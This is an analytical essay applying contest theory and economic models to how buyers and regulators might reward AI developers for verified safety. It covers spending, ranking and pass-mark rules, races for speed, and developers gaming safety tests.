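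Under the pass-mark rule, A still wins if only its own system passes, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *b*), and wins half the time if both pass, but it no longer gains anything if both fail. Its chance of winning is therefore *a*(1 − *b*/2), and investing is worth (*p* − *q*)*V*(1 − *b*/2). This is 60 × 0.6 = 36 if B also invests and 60 × 0.9 = 54 if B doesn't. So both invest when *c* is below 36, exactly one invests when *c* is between 36 and 54, and neither invests when *c* is above 54.

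The next table gives the outcome at four different costs, with each developer's expected profit in brackets.

| Cost of investing | Spending rule | Ranking rule | Pass-mark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Both invest (30 each) | Both invest (30 each) | Both invest (28 each) |
| 33 | Both invest (17 each) | Neither invests (50 each) | Both invest (15 each) |
| 45 | Both invest (5 each) | Neither invests (50 each) | One invests (27 for the investor, 12 for the other) |
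| 60 | Neither invests (50 each) | Neither invests (50 each) | Neither invests (18 each) |

Both developers invest over the widest range of costs under the spending rule, because an investor is certain to beat a developer that hasn't invested. Under the ranking rule, an investor can still lose to a rival that got lucky without investing. If *w* is the chance that a lone investor wins, both developers invest up to a cost of (*w* − 1/2)*V*. With the pass-or-fail check, *w* is 0.8 and the limit is 30. A more precise check that raised *w* to 0.95 would raise the limit to 45, close to the spending rule's 50.

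But the health service cares about the system it receives, and the choice under the spending rule doesn't depend on the system itself. The chance that the contract goes to a system that would pass the check is as follows.

| Cost of investing | Spending rule | Ranking rule | Pass-mark rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 96% | 96% |
| 33 | 80% | 36% | 96% |
| 45 | 80% | 36% | 84% |
| 60 | 20% | 36% | 36% |

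At a cost of 20, both developers invest under every rule, but checking the results raises the chance of a passing system from 80 to 96 per cent because the health service can avoid a system that failed. At a cost of 45, the pass-mark rule gives a slightly better result than the spending rule with half as much investment. The ranking rule does badly at both 33 and 45 because it gives developers too little reason to invest, and 64 per cent of the time the contract then goes to a system that failed.

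When investing costs 45, each developer would prefer to be the only one that invests, because the investor expects 27 and the other expects 12. If A can announce its investment first and B believes it, B does best by not investing. If they decide at the same time and neither knows what the other will do, there is also an equilibrium in which each invests half the time. Neither invests a quarter of the time, and the chance of a passing system drops to 75 per cent.

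### When joint investment also benefits the developers

Under the spending and ranking rules, one of the two developers always wins the prize, so investing can't increase what they earn together. As in the lottery contest, both would prefer an agreement not to invest. If investing costs 20, each expects to earn 30 when both invest and 50 when neither does.

The pass-mark rule changes this because neither developer wins the prize if both systems fail. When neither invests, both systems fail 64 per cent of the time, and each developer expects 18. When both invest, both fail 4 per cent of the time, and each expects 48 − *c*. Joint investment therefore leaves both better off when *c* is below 30. At a cost of 20, for example, each earns 28 instead of 18. An agreement to cut safety would then hurt both companies, so a health service has less reason to worry when developers talk to each other.

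Between 30 and 36, the old problem returns. At 33, each developer expects 15 when both invest and 18 when neither does, yet investing is still each one's best choice. A and B would both gain from agreeing not to invest, but either would gain even more by breaking the agreement.

All of this depends on whether the developers believe that the health service will refuse both systems if both fail. A health service that badly needs the software may be tempted to buy one anyway. If A and B are sure that it will buy one, the pass-mark rule becomes a ranking rule, and neither invests at a cost of 33. With the numbers above, both invest at that cost only if they believe that the health service is at least 50 per cent likely to refuse. A regulator with a legal duty to refuse permission would probably convince them more easily than a buyer with patients waiting for treatment.

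### How hard the check should be

The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 describe a check that separates careful developers from careless ones fairly well. Changing them changes the limit on *c*, except under the spending rule, where the limit is always 50 because it doesn't depend on the check.

| Chance of passing with / without investment | Ranking rule: both invest below | Pass-mark rule: both invest below | Pass-mark rule: at least one invests below | Pass-mark rule: both gain from joint investment below |
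|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 30 | 36 | 54 | 30 |
| 0.8 / 0 | 40 | 48 | 80 | 48 |
| 0.8 / 0.6 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.4 / 0.2 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 14 |
| 1 / 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The gap between *p* and *q* matters most. A test gives developers little reason to invest if careless ones pass it 60 per cent of the time, or if careful ones fail it 60 per cent of the time and so often waste their investment. When no system can pass without investment, the pass-mark rule works much better, and joint investment benefits the developers at every cost where both choose to invest.

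For any values of *p* and *q*, the highest cost at which both developers invest is at least as high under the pass-mark rule as under the ranking rule, and no higher than under the spending rule. The pass-mark rule can support higher costs than the ranking rule because a rival sometimes invests and still fails. A developer that passes then wins the contract under both rules, but one that also fails gets a coin toss under the ranking rule and nothing under the pass-mark rule. If developers that invest always passed, the two rules would have the same cost limit.

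A buyer can't choose *p* and *q* separately, since a higher standard lowers both. The model of repeated attempts suggests roughly how high to set the standard. Without one, A and B make 25 attempts each. If the health service sets a standard that one attempt in 20 meets, each makes about 28. If only one attempt in 1,000 meets the standard, the first attempt has an expected value of 0.1 and costs 1, so nobody tries. A standard that is too high therefore discourages investment, as a rival's unbeatable head start does, except that nobody collects the prize.

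In *Tournaments with a Standard*, Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024) find the standard that gets the most effort from identical contestants when scores include random errors. When most scores cluster around one value, the best standard is the most common score in equilibrium, because a standard set there gives a little extra effort the best chance of turning a fail into a pass.

With normal errors, a standard deviation of 10 and a cost of *x*²/2, setting the standard at the most common score raises the safety that each developer adds from 2.8 to 3.4 points. But both systems fall short a quarter of the time, and the health service then awards no contract. Drugov and colleagues assume that the organiser cares only about effort, so it loses nothing when the prize is not awarded. A health service that needs a working system might well prefer a lower standard.

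They cite a 2004 contest in which the American defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for the fastest driverless car over a 142-mile course. The best vehicle covered 7.32 miles, and nobody qualified for the prize. The contest was not necessarily a failure, because DARPA wanted to stimulate research, but a buyer who needed a driverless car would not have got one.

A single prize for the top score isn't always best either. Drugov and colleagues find that it works best when very high scores are rare, as with normally distributed errors. When occasional scores lie far above the rest, an organiser should instead divide the budget into equal payments and give one to each contestant that meets the standard. The developers then no longer compete with each other. This could suit safety research if progress depended on rare breakthroughs, because one company's lucky breakthrough wouldn't discourage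 the other from ordinary careful work.

In one respect, a pass mark does require more of the judge than a ranking. If the outside body's test turns out harder than intended, both scores fall and the ranking stays the same, but two acceptable systems may fail a fixed standard. Lazear and Rosen recommend rankings where it is cheaper to compare people than to measure what each has produced. Drugov and colleagues reply that deciding whether someone has met a standard is arguably no harder than comparing two people. In safety testing, though, someone has to decide how safe is safe enough before anyone can apply the standard, whereas a judge can compare two systems without deciding that.

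### More rivals and shared flaws

Adding rivals lowers the highest cost at which every developer is willing to invest. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, that limit for three developers is 33 under the spending rule, 24 under the ranking rule and 25 under the pass-mark rule. For five, the limits are 20, 15 and 15. The ranking and pass-mark limits converge because five careful developers almost never all fail, so the threat to withhold the prize has little effect. Developers also benefit less from joint investment. Under the pass-mark rule, five developers gain from it only if it costs each less than about 6.5.

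The example assumes that the two systems fail independently. That may be wrong for AI developers that train similar systems on similar data and use similar safety methods. At the other extreme, both systems face exactly the same difficulty, so two careful developers pass or fail together. The limit for joint investment under the pass-mark rule then falls from 36 to 30, the same as under the ranking rule. The chance that at least one of two careful developers passes falls from 96 to 80 per cent, because the second developer's investment no longer adds to it.

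Real developers can also invest a little rather than all or nothing. At a cost of 33, the ranking rule produces no investment in the example, but a developer would still buy the first few improvements if they were cheap. The limits are therefore better for comparing the rules' incentives than for predicting where investment suddenly stops. The example also ignores the harm an unsafe system might do to its own developer. If a failed system does 20 worth of damage to its developer's reputation, whether or not it wins the contract, investing reduces the expected loss by 12, so every limit for joint investment between two developers rises by 12.

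### What existing models of AI competition cover

No published paper or post appears to compare a spending rule with a verification rule for AI developers. The predictions above come from general contest theory and the invented example, and nobody has tested them on AI companies. The closest models are about other choices.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* keeps the shares of research fixed and measures how strongly competition pushes developers to go faster. In an earlier model it describes, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to approach a rising safety threshold, and a disaster would harm both. The firms race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources toward speed. Jensen and colleagues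 study safety subsidies, which lower the cost of safety but don't make one developer's reward depend on being safer than another.

In Tsoy's supply chain, firms invest in safety because unsafe models cost them money, and the model provider invests in it because it can then charge more for access. Both motives are closer to the reputational loss in the example than to a prize. Tsoy also suggests studying asymmetric firms in future work, and contest theory suggests that differences between firms could matter a lot.

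In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study when firms deploy AI systems whose safety is uncertain. A first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. Firms may also wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experience. Similar technology also causes problems under a pass-mark rule, but for a different reason.

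In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Contest theory predicts that a developer far behind in a safety ranking will also neglect safety, because it has little hope of catching up. A pass mark within its reach would give it a reason to keep investing in safety, since it could still win if the leader failed to reach the mark. Running the same experiment with a prize for the safer participant, with and without a pass mark, would test both predictions.

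## Does a prize for safety survive when being first also pays?

Winning the health service's contract is only one way for A or B to make money. The first developer to sell a capable medical system may also sign up private hospitals and attract investors before its rival has anything to offer. Developers then have to weigh a prize for safety against a prize for speed, and working towards one may make them less likely to win the other.

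### How a lead turns into safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works. If the system doesn't work, it causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

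A working system is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − *e* to a rival team, where *e* is *enmity*, or how much a team minds a rival's win. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's win is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* explains that when enmity is 0.4, a rival's win is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

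Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, but safety has a maximum of 1, while capability runs from 0 to a maximum, *µ*, that depends on the technology. A lead of 0.1 therefore means that a team can choose a safety level 0.1 higher than its rival's and still tie, not that it is 10 per cent ahead.

Suppose A leads B by 0.1, enmity is 0.4, and both know this. If A chose a safety of 0.5, B would overtake it with a safety just under 0.4, because that would be worth almost 0.4 to B, while letting A win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If A chooses a safety of *s*, B gets about *s* − 0.1 by overtaking and 0.6*s* by letting A win. These are equal when *s* is 0.25, so A chooses that safety. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, A finishes first with a system that has a 75 per cent chance of causing a disaster, although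 disaster is the outcome both developers like least.

Armstrong and colleagues also study the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety of ε then raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s·e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n* with *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*e·n*), again up to a maximum of 1. The next table uses their formulas to give the probability of disaster when the maximum capability is 2.

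| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.4 | 0% | 16% | 19% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.4 | 0% | 36% | 39% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals, more enmity between them, and more knowledge of each other's capabilities all raise the risk here. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut safety. This complicates a safety contest, because an outside body that examines both systems could easily reveal how capable they are.

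But the danger depends on what the teams learn. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, rivals compete less if they discover that their capabilities are far apart, but may cut more corners if they discover that they are close. The paper also finds that, under most conditions, a race is at least as dangerous when small leads count for more. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, even the smallest lead always wins.

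Sharing the winnings can make such a race safer. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, developers promise in advance to give part of any enormous profit to good causes, so the loser has less to regret. If A and B each pledge half, and would mind the donation as much as a rival's profit, their effective enmity falls from 0.4 to 0.25. With the same lead of 0.1, A's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.4.

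A prize for safety could have a similar effect. Suppose the safer developer also receives a prize worth *v*, where a working system is worth 1 to its maker, and a disaster would destroy the prize too. B forfeits the prize if it overtakes A by being less safe, but if it lets A win, it can be as careful as it likes and collect the prize. B therefore has no reason to overtake unless A's safety exceeds A's lead divided by *e* − *v*. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.4, a prize of 0.2 doubles how safe A can be without being overtaken, from 0.25 to 0.5, and a prize of 0.3 lets A be completely safe. This extension covers only B's temptation to overtake, but A might also give up first place to win the safety prize.

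### When developers slow down

Armstrong and colleagues' teams have a fixed capability and make a single choice. Three models from 2026 relax these assumptions in different ways.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. As the number of firms grows, firms shift resources towards speed. Each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level, after which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

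In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe caused by a rival would also hurt a firm that had dropped out of the race, so the firm may as well stay in and hope to win. A safety prize would have to attract firms that are already racing towards an outcome they expect to regret.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, since each can then do more safety work alongside its capability research. The model doesn't include a safety prize, but prize money is also a resource, so the model suggests that a winner in a crowded market might spend much of it on going faster.

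*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line, in which two firms can each move at any pace from a complete pause to full speed and change it at any moment. A rising safety threshold, which neither firm controls, represents the state of safety research and institutions. There is no risk until the more capable firm passes the threshold. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and moving further past the threshold never lowers the risk. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows, but both gain if they advance equally.

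Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms go at full speed, and the safety threshold rises half as fast as the firms can advance. Keeping to the threshold then lowers each firm's annual profit growth by 5 percentage points. If racing carries a constant disaster rate of more than 5 per cent a year, two firms that keep to the threshold do better than two that race. But this comparison leaves out what one firm could gain by pulling ahead while the other held back.

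Once Fudenberg and Koh take that temptation into account, racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, and *pacing*, their term for a pattern of restraint, is the only one at high risk. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, so what the firms expect of each other matters. Even pacing firms aren't always safe. A firm in the lead may run some way past the threshold before it pauses, and a firm behind goes at full speed until it catches up.

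Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. A safety contest could therefore help if the methods it produced raised the threshold for everyone. Fudenberg and Koh, however, take the speed at which the threshold rises as given. Even if safety advanced almost as fast as the firms could advance, racing would remain an equilibrium at low enough levels of risk.

Secrecy undermines pacing because a firm that hides new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Openness about capabilities therefore helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though it can do harm in Armstrong and colleagues' race. Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, so they can use information about their rivals only to work out how much safety they need to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so either can respond if the other speeds up. Leading AI companies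 release new systems every few months, so they are probably more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models a race between three companies that divide their computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. A commercial prize depends on who arrives first, and a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have. The companies start with AI that automates machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they take 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 4.1 per cent.

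Requiring more safety work achieves much less. If every company has to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, Gan finds that the risk falls only to 53.6 per cent. His equations and published parameters give that figure if each company raises the share it spends on capability research from 50 per cent to 75, all that the safety requirement leaves, and finishes in just under 16 months. If the companies kept that share at 50 per cent, the risk would be about 46 per cent. Faster racing cancels about a quarter of the reduction in risk that the requirement would otherwise achieve.

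A real company would probably not go that far. In Gan's model, companies gain nothing from serving customers during the race, so they lose nothing by diverting computing power from customers. But the example shows a weakness in any rule that requires safety spending without limiting speed, since a developer can meet the requirement and still use its remaining resources to go faster. Gan makes the same objection to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

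Gan presents his figures as a scenario, and they rest on other people's judgments. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, as does the assumption that a system of government-capped risk would lower the probability to about 40 per cent. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and he sets the importance of early arrival to produce that result. His model therefore can't show that the commercial prize makes companies race at that speed, because he assumes the speed and calculates how strong the incentive would have to be to produce it.

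The result also depends on how dangerous the race is to begin with. If the risk at full speed is 75 per cent, removing the commercial prize as the first step closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the risk is 25 per cent, it closes 69 per cent. Removing the prize closes less of the gap if Gan first makes each company bear the full danger it creates.

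In both economists' models, a company that slows down can influence the others, though perhaps not by much. UChicago Harris reports that rivals should respond to a credible commitment to slow down by slowing down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's calculation, rivals slow down only part of the way, so risk falls by less than it would under a rule for all companies. Their response depends on how the market divides the prize, and in some cases they may not slow down in response at all.

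Competition can also make developers too slow to deploy. Choi and colleagues give two firms a choice between deploying a possibly unsafe system now and testing it first. Deployment shows everyone whether the system is safe, while testing gives only an imperfect signal. If the two systems share the same flaws and testing is imprecise, a firm can learn more by watching its rival deploy than by testing its own system. Both may then wait even when their joint profit would be highest if both deployed at once. Better tests remove this reason to wait but not the advantage of moving first, so firms that were too cautious may instead race to deploy too early. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the firms go from deploying too early to waiting too long. When the risk is high enough, neither would deploy early even if they decided together.

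### Taking away the gain from cutting corners

An outside check can change a speed race without offering a separate prize, by preventing unsafe developers from profiting. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a developer is either safe, which costs *c*, or unsafe, which costs nothing and makes it *s* times as fast. Two developers share a benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. With probability *p*, an unsafe developer is found out and earns nothing in that round.

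Han and colleagues set the benefit at 4, the cost of safety at 1 and the speed advantage at 1.5. If A and B are both safe, each earns *b*/2 − *c* = 1. If only A is unsafe, it takes 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent, of the benefit. That gives it 2.4 with no safety cost, but it keeps the money only if it escapes detection. In a single round, being safe is A's best reply to a safe rival if

*b*/2 − *c* ≥ (1 − *p*)·*s·b*/(*s* + 1)

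With these numbers, the condition is 1 ≥ 2.4(1 − *p*), so *p* has to be at least 58 per cent. If the inspector catches only half of all corner-cutting, A can expect 1.2 from being unsafe and 1 from being safe.

With more rivals, inspectors must detect unsafe developers more reliably. If three developers share the same benefit of 4, each earns only 0.33 when all are safe, while a single unsafe one would earn 1.71 if undetected. The chance of detection must then reach 81 per cent to deter unsafe development. With four developers, the cost of safety equals each one's share of the benefit, so even certain detection would only make them indifferent between being safe and unsafe.

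If the rival is already unsafe, A's better choice depends on who receives the money that a caught developer loses. If nobody receives it, A earns 0.6 by being safe and 2(1 − *p*) by being unsafe, so it prefers safety only if *p* is at least 70 per cent. Between 58 and 70 per cent, mutual safety and mutual corner-cutting are both equilibria, and an industry that starts out careless may stay that way. If a developer with a clean record receives its rival's forfeited share, safety becomes the better reply to an unsafe rival once *p* reaches 43 per cent, because a careful developer gains whenever the inspector catches the other one. The forfeited share works as a small safety prize, and above 43 per cent the industry can't get stuck in mutual corner-cutting.

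These thresholds apply to a single round. Han and colleagues also include a much larger prize, 10,000, for whoever completes the race first. If a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish, the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with an ordinary benefit of 4. An unsafe developer that is detected loses only the ordinary benefit, so detection hardly matters in a short race. The main restraint is the probability, *p*ᵣ, that a setback wipes out everything earned by a developer that always cuts corners.

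Comparing average earnings per round gives two thresholds for *p*ᵣ. Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*ᵣ, so they earn less if *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 per cent when *s* is 1.5. A developer that considers its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe chooses safety only if *p*ᵣ is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 per cent for the same *s*. This threshold is higher because a safe developer loses the race to an unsafe rival. Between 33 and 78 per cent, both developers would earn more if both were safe, but unsafe development spreads when Han and colleagues let developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

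In a very long race, the final prize is so distant that ordinary earnings matter more. Detection becomes useful again, and unsafe developers become rare when either detection or setbacks are likely enough. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk in some conditions, because unsafe developers move faster and earn more. But they measure welfare by the average earnings of the developers in the race. They show that their results hold when a setback also harms other developers, but they still don't count harm to patients.

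The health service's ability to deter carelessness depends heavily on which earnings an inspector can take away. Even very good detection may not deter a careless developer that risks only this year's contract revenue and keeps its lead in the global market.

### Evidence from races for speed

Scientists who compete to publish first provide some real-world evidence. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein study structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The biologists deposit these structures in a public database that includes objective measures of quality. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and researchers finished those structures faster and to a lower standard. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about being first. This makes it more likely that racing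 lowered the quality, rather than the promising proteins simply being harder to study. Researchers rushed even though quality in this field is easy to measure afterward, presumably because being first brought the larger reward.

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* comes closer to AI development. Its main analysis uses 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs. In each round, participants advanced one step if they chose safe development and one and a half if they chose unsafe development. Each round's payoffs were those of Han and colleagues' model without detection, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one.

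The experimenters varied the risk of unsafe development. A participant who won or tied the race after choosing unsafe development every time had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group. Choosing it half the time halved that risk. Losers faced no such risk and kept their earnings from the individual rounds.

Participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent, and the prize helps explain why. In a nine-round race, two participants who were always safe would each earn 59. If one of them chose unsafe development once, that participant would finish half a step ahead and expect to earn about 99, even allowing for a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. As in Armstrong and colleagues' race, even a tiny lead wins the whole prize, so a small sacrifice of safety can seem worthwhile if the rival doesn't make one too.

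The experimenters' planned comparison of the 60 and 90 per cent groups found no significant difference. Participants' general attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices either. The findings about falling behind come from later, exploratory analyses and vary in strength. The clearest is that participants had a little under twice the odds of choosing unsafe development if their opponent had just chosen it.

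The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When a participant and their opponent had both chosen safe development in the previous round, each additional step of lead lowered the participant's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate is barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen unsafe development, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of another unsafe choice. Falling behind may therefore make careful competitors more likely to cut corners, but the data don't show that it affects everyone the same way.

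Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and extended it to races with up to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they confirmed that their software applied the rules correctly and tested the models' understanding with 41 short questions on topics such as the rules, the current state of the race, the effect of a move and the final payoffs. They also varied the wording and the labels for the two choices, without changing the game, to see whether the models' decisions stayed the same.

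A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected payoff. Giving a model the correct arithmetic or changing its required answer format could change its later choices. The seven models also followed different patterns, and some with similar overall rates of unsafe development reacted differently to the level of risk, the opponent's last move or their own position. Adding competitors had no consistent effect.

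Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and instructions they tested. If a model can't correctly identify whether it is ahead, its choices can't show how a company would react to being ahead, even if they look plausible. Simulated races between language models are therefore poor evidence about AI companies, at least until the models pass tests of this ability.

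All three studies examine rewards for speed, and none offered a prize for verified safety. They show how strongly first place can attract people, but not whether adding a safety prize would change their behaviour.

### How large the safety prize has to be

Suppose A and B compete for two separate prizes, one worth *B* for finishing first and another worth *V* for safety. Haste raises a developer's chance of finishing first by *f*. Care raises its chance of winning the safety prize by *d*, costs *c*, and avoids an expected loss *L* from accidents and lawsuits. A developer is careful if

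*d·V* + *L* > *f·B* + *c*

The safety prize therefore has to be worth more than (*f·B* + *c* − *L*)/*d*.

In the earlier example of a simple speed race, *B* is 10, *f* is 0.5, *L* is 2 and *c* is zero. The next table shows how large the safety prize must be for both developers to be careful. The percentages are the chances that a careful system and a hasty system each pass the check.

| How the judge awards the safety prize | Care raises the chance of winning it by | Safety prize has to exceed |
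|---|---|---|
| Always recognises the safer system | 0.50 | 6 |
| Ranking rule, 80% and 20% pass | 0.30 | 10 |
| Pass-mark rule, 80% and 20% pass | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| Ranking rule, 80% and 60% pass | 0.10 | 30 |

Under a ranking rule, the safety prize must be as large as the prize for speed if the check passes 80 per cent of careful systems and 20 per cent of hasty ones. If the check can barely tell the systems apart, the safety prize must be three times as large as the speed prize. A buyer who can't afford a bigger prize could get the same result by paying for a better check.

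A pass-mark rule needs a somewhat smaller prize, for the same reason it supports joint investment at higher costs. If the prize is between 5.6 and 8.3, one developer is careful and the other hurries.

Few buyers could offer a safety prize large enough to offset the commercial value of leading the AI market. Leaving aside accidents and the cost of care, a €100 million safety contract awarded under a ranking rule with the more accurate check can offset a speed prize of at most €60 million. If being first were worth €1 billion, the safety prize would have to be worth almost €1.7 billion. It can be smaller when the race isn't close, because rushing then has less effect on who finishes first.

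This problem can be avoided by letting a developer collect the prize for speed only if its system passes the check. The contract, or permission to sell, then goes to the first developer that passes. If A and B are both careful, each wins 48 per cent of the time with the more accurate check. If A hurries while B is careful, A finishes first but passes, and so wins, only 20 per cent of the time. If B hurries, A wins 64 per cent of the time by being careful and 18 per cent by hurrying too. A therefore does better by being careful whatever B does, and as long as care requires only extra time, the size of the prize doesn't change this. Like detection in Han and colleagues' model, the check removes the gain from cutting corners, but here it applies to the whole prize.

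The arrangement depends on how often careless systems pass the test. If they passed 60 per cent of the time, hurrying would again be the better choice, whatever the size of the prize. Retakes could also make hurrying the better choice. If hurrying let A take the test three times before B was ready, with an independent 20 per cent chance of passing each time, A would pass at least once 49 per cent of the time. That is slightly more than the 48 per cent it could expect by being careful, so the buyer would have to limit retakes or make A wait between them.

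## What happens to investment when the judge can be misled?

A developer can get a better result without making its system safer. It can retake a test until a careless system happens to pass, train the system on questions like those in the test, hire a lenient auditor, or show the auditor only what went well. Luck decides which developer benefits from a judge's honest errors, but when developers can influence the errors, each has to decide how much to invest in making its system safer and how much in making it look safer.

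### Real safety and manipulation

Suppose each developer's score is *x* + *m* plus a random error. As in Lazear and Rosen's tournament, *x* is the safety that the developer adds, at a cost of *x*²/2. The new term, *m*, is manipulation, the points that the developer gains without making its system any safer. Manipulation costs *km*²/2, so *k* is its cost relative to the same number of points of real safety. If *k* is 0.25, ten points of manipulation cost a quarter as much as ten points of safety.

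The judge sees only the total score. One more point therefore raises a developer's chance of winning by the same amount wherever it comes from. Between equal rivals that amount is the *g*(0) of Lazear and Rosen's model, or *g* for short. With a prize of *V*, each developer again adds safety until the next point costs *Vg*, and now does the same with manipulation:

*x* = *Vg* and *m* = *Vg*/*k*

The next table gives the results for several invented cases.

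| Contract | Standard deviation of the error | *k* | Real safety added | Manipulation | Each developer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | Manipulation impossible | 2.8 | 0 | 46 |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 45 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 42 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 11.3 | 30 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.25 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 20 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 14.1 | 19 |

Manipulation is always 1/*k* times real safety. When *k* is 0.25, manipulation makes up four fifths of the points that each developer adds. Doubling the contract's value doubles both real safety and manipulation, and a more precise test also raises both in proportion. The buyer can improve the ratio of real safety to manipulation only by making manipulation more expensive.

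When *k* is 0.25 and the contract is worth 100, each developer spends about 16 on manipulation, and the two efforts cancel out. Either would lose by stopping alone, but both would earn more if neither could manipulate. They may therefore support rules against gaming the test, even though they still prefer the test to be imprecise.

When manipulation is easy, there is also a limit to how precise a test can usefully be. No level of investment is stable if the test's standard deviation is below a certain threshold, which rises from about 2.8 to a little over 6 when *k* is 0.25.

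### The right winner with the wrong score

Suppose both systems start with a true safety of 50. When *k* is 0.25 and the contract is worth 100, each developer raises its system to 52.8, but the scores average 64.1. If the health service only wants to know which system is safer, the manipulation does no harm, because it adds the same 11.3 points to both scores. Even if A starts 5 points ahead, both developers inflate their scores equally, and A is as likely to win as in an honest contest.

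Inflated scores matter once the health service compares them with a standard. If it considers 60 safe enough, it will usually accept either system, although both are actually about 7 points short. This weakens its threat to reject both systems under the pass-mark rule. A judge who knew *k* could subtract the 11.3 points or raise the standard by the same amount. But the developers know most about how easily they can manipulate a test, and *k* falls whenever one of them finds a new trick.

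A ranking becomes distorted when one developer is better at manipulation. Suppose *k* is 0.25 for A and 1 for B. A then adds 9.9 points of manipulation and B adds 2.5, so A wins 70 per cent of the time even though its system is no safer. B would have to start about 8.5 points safer to have an even chance. Both also add slightly less real safety, 2.5 points instead of 2.8, just as they would if A had a head start.

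### Rewarding only what the judge can measure

In the model above, manipulation wastes money but doesn't take anything away from safety work. In practice, the same engineers may do both. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, show why an employer facing a similar problem may pay a fixed wage even when it has good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. If only some duties earn a bonus, workers will shift their attention to those. A teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test results, for instance, has a reason to neglect whatever the test leaves out.

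Suppose A has 20 safety engineers, who can work on hazards that the outside body tests or on hazards that it doesn't. Protection in each area grows with the square root of the number of engineers working on it. Before there is a prize, both areas matter equally to A, perhaps because of lawsuits, so it assigns ten engineers to each. If a prize makes protection against the tested hazards worth twice as much to A, A moves six engineers to those hazards, which leaves 16 on them and four on the rest.

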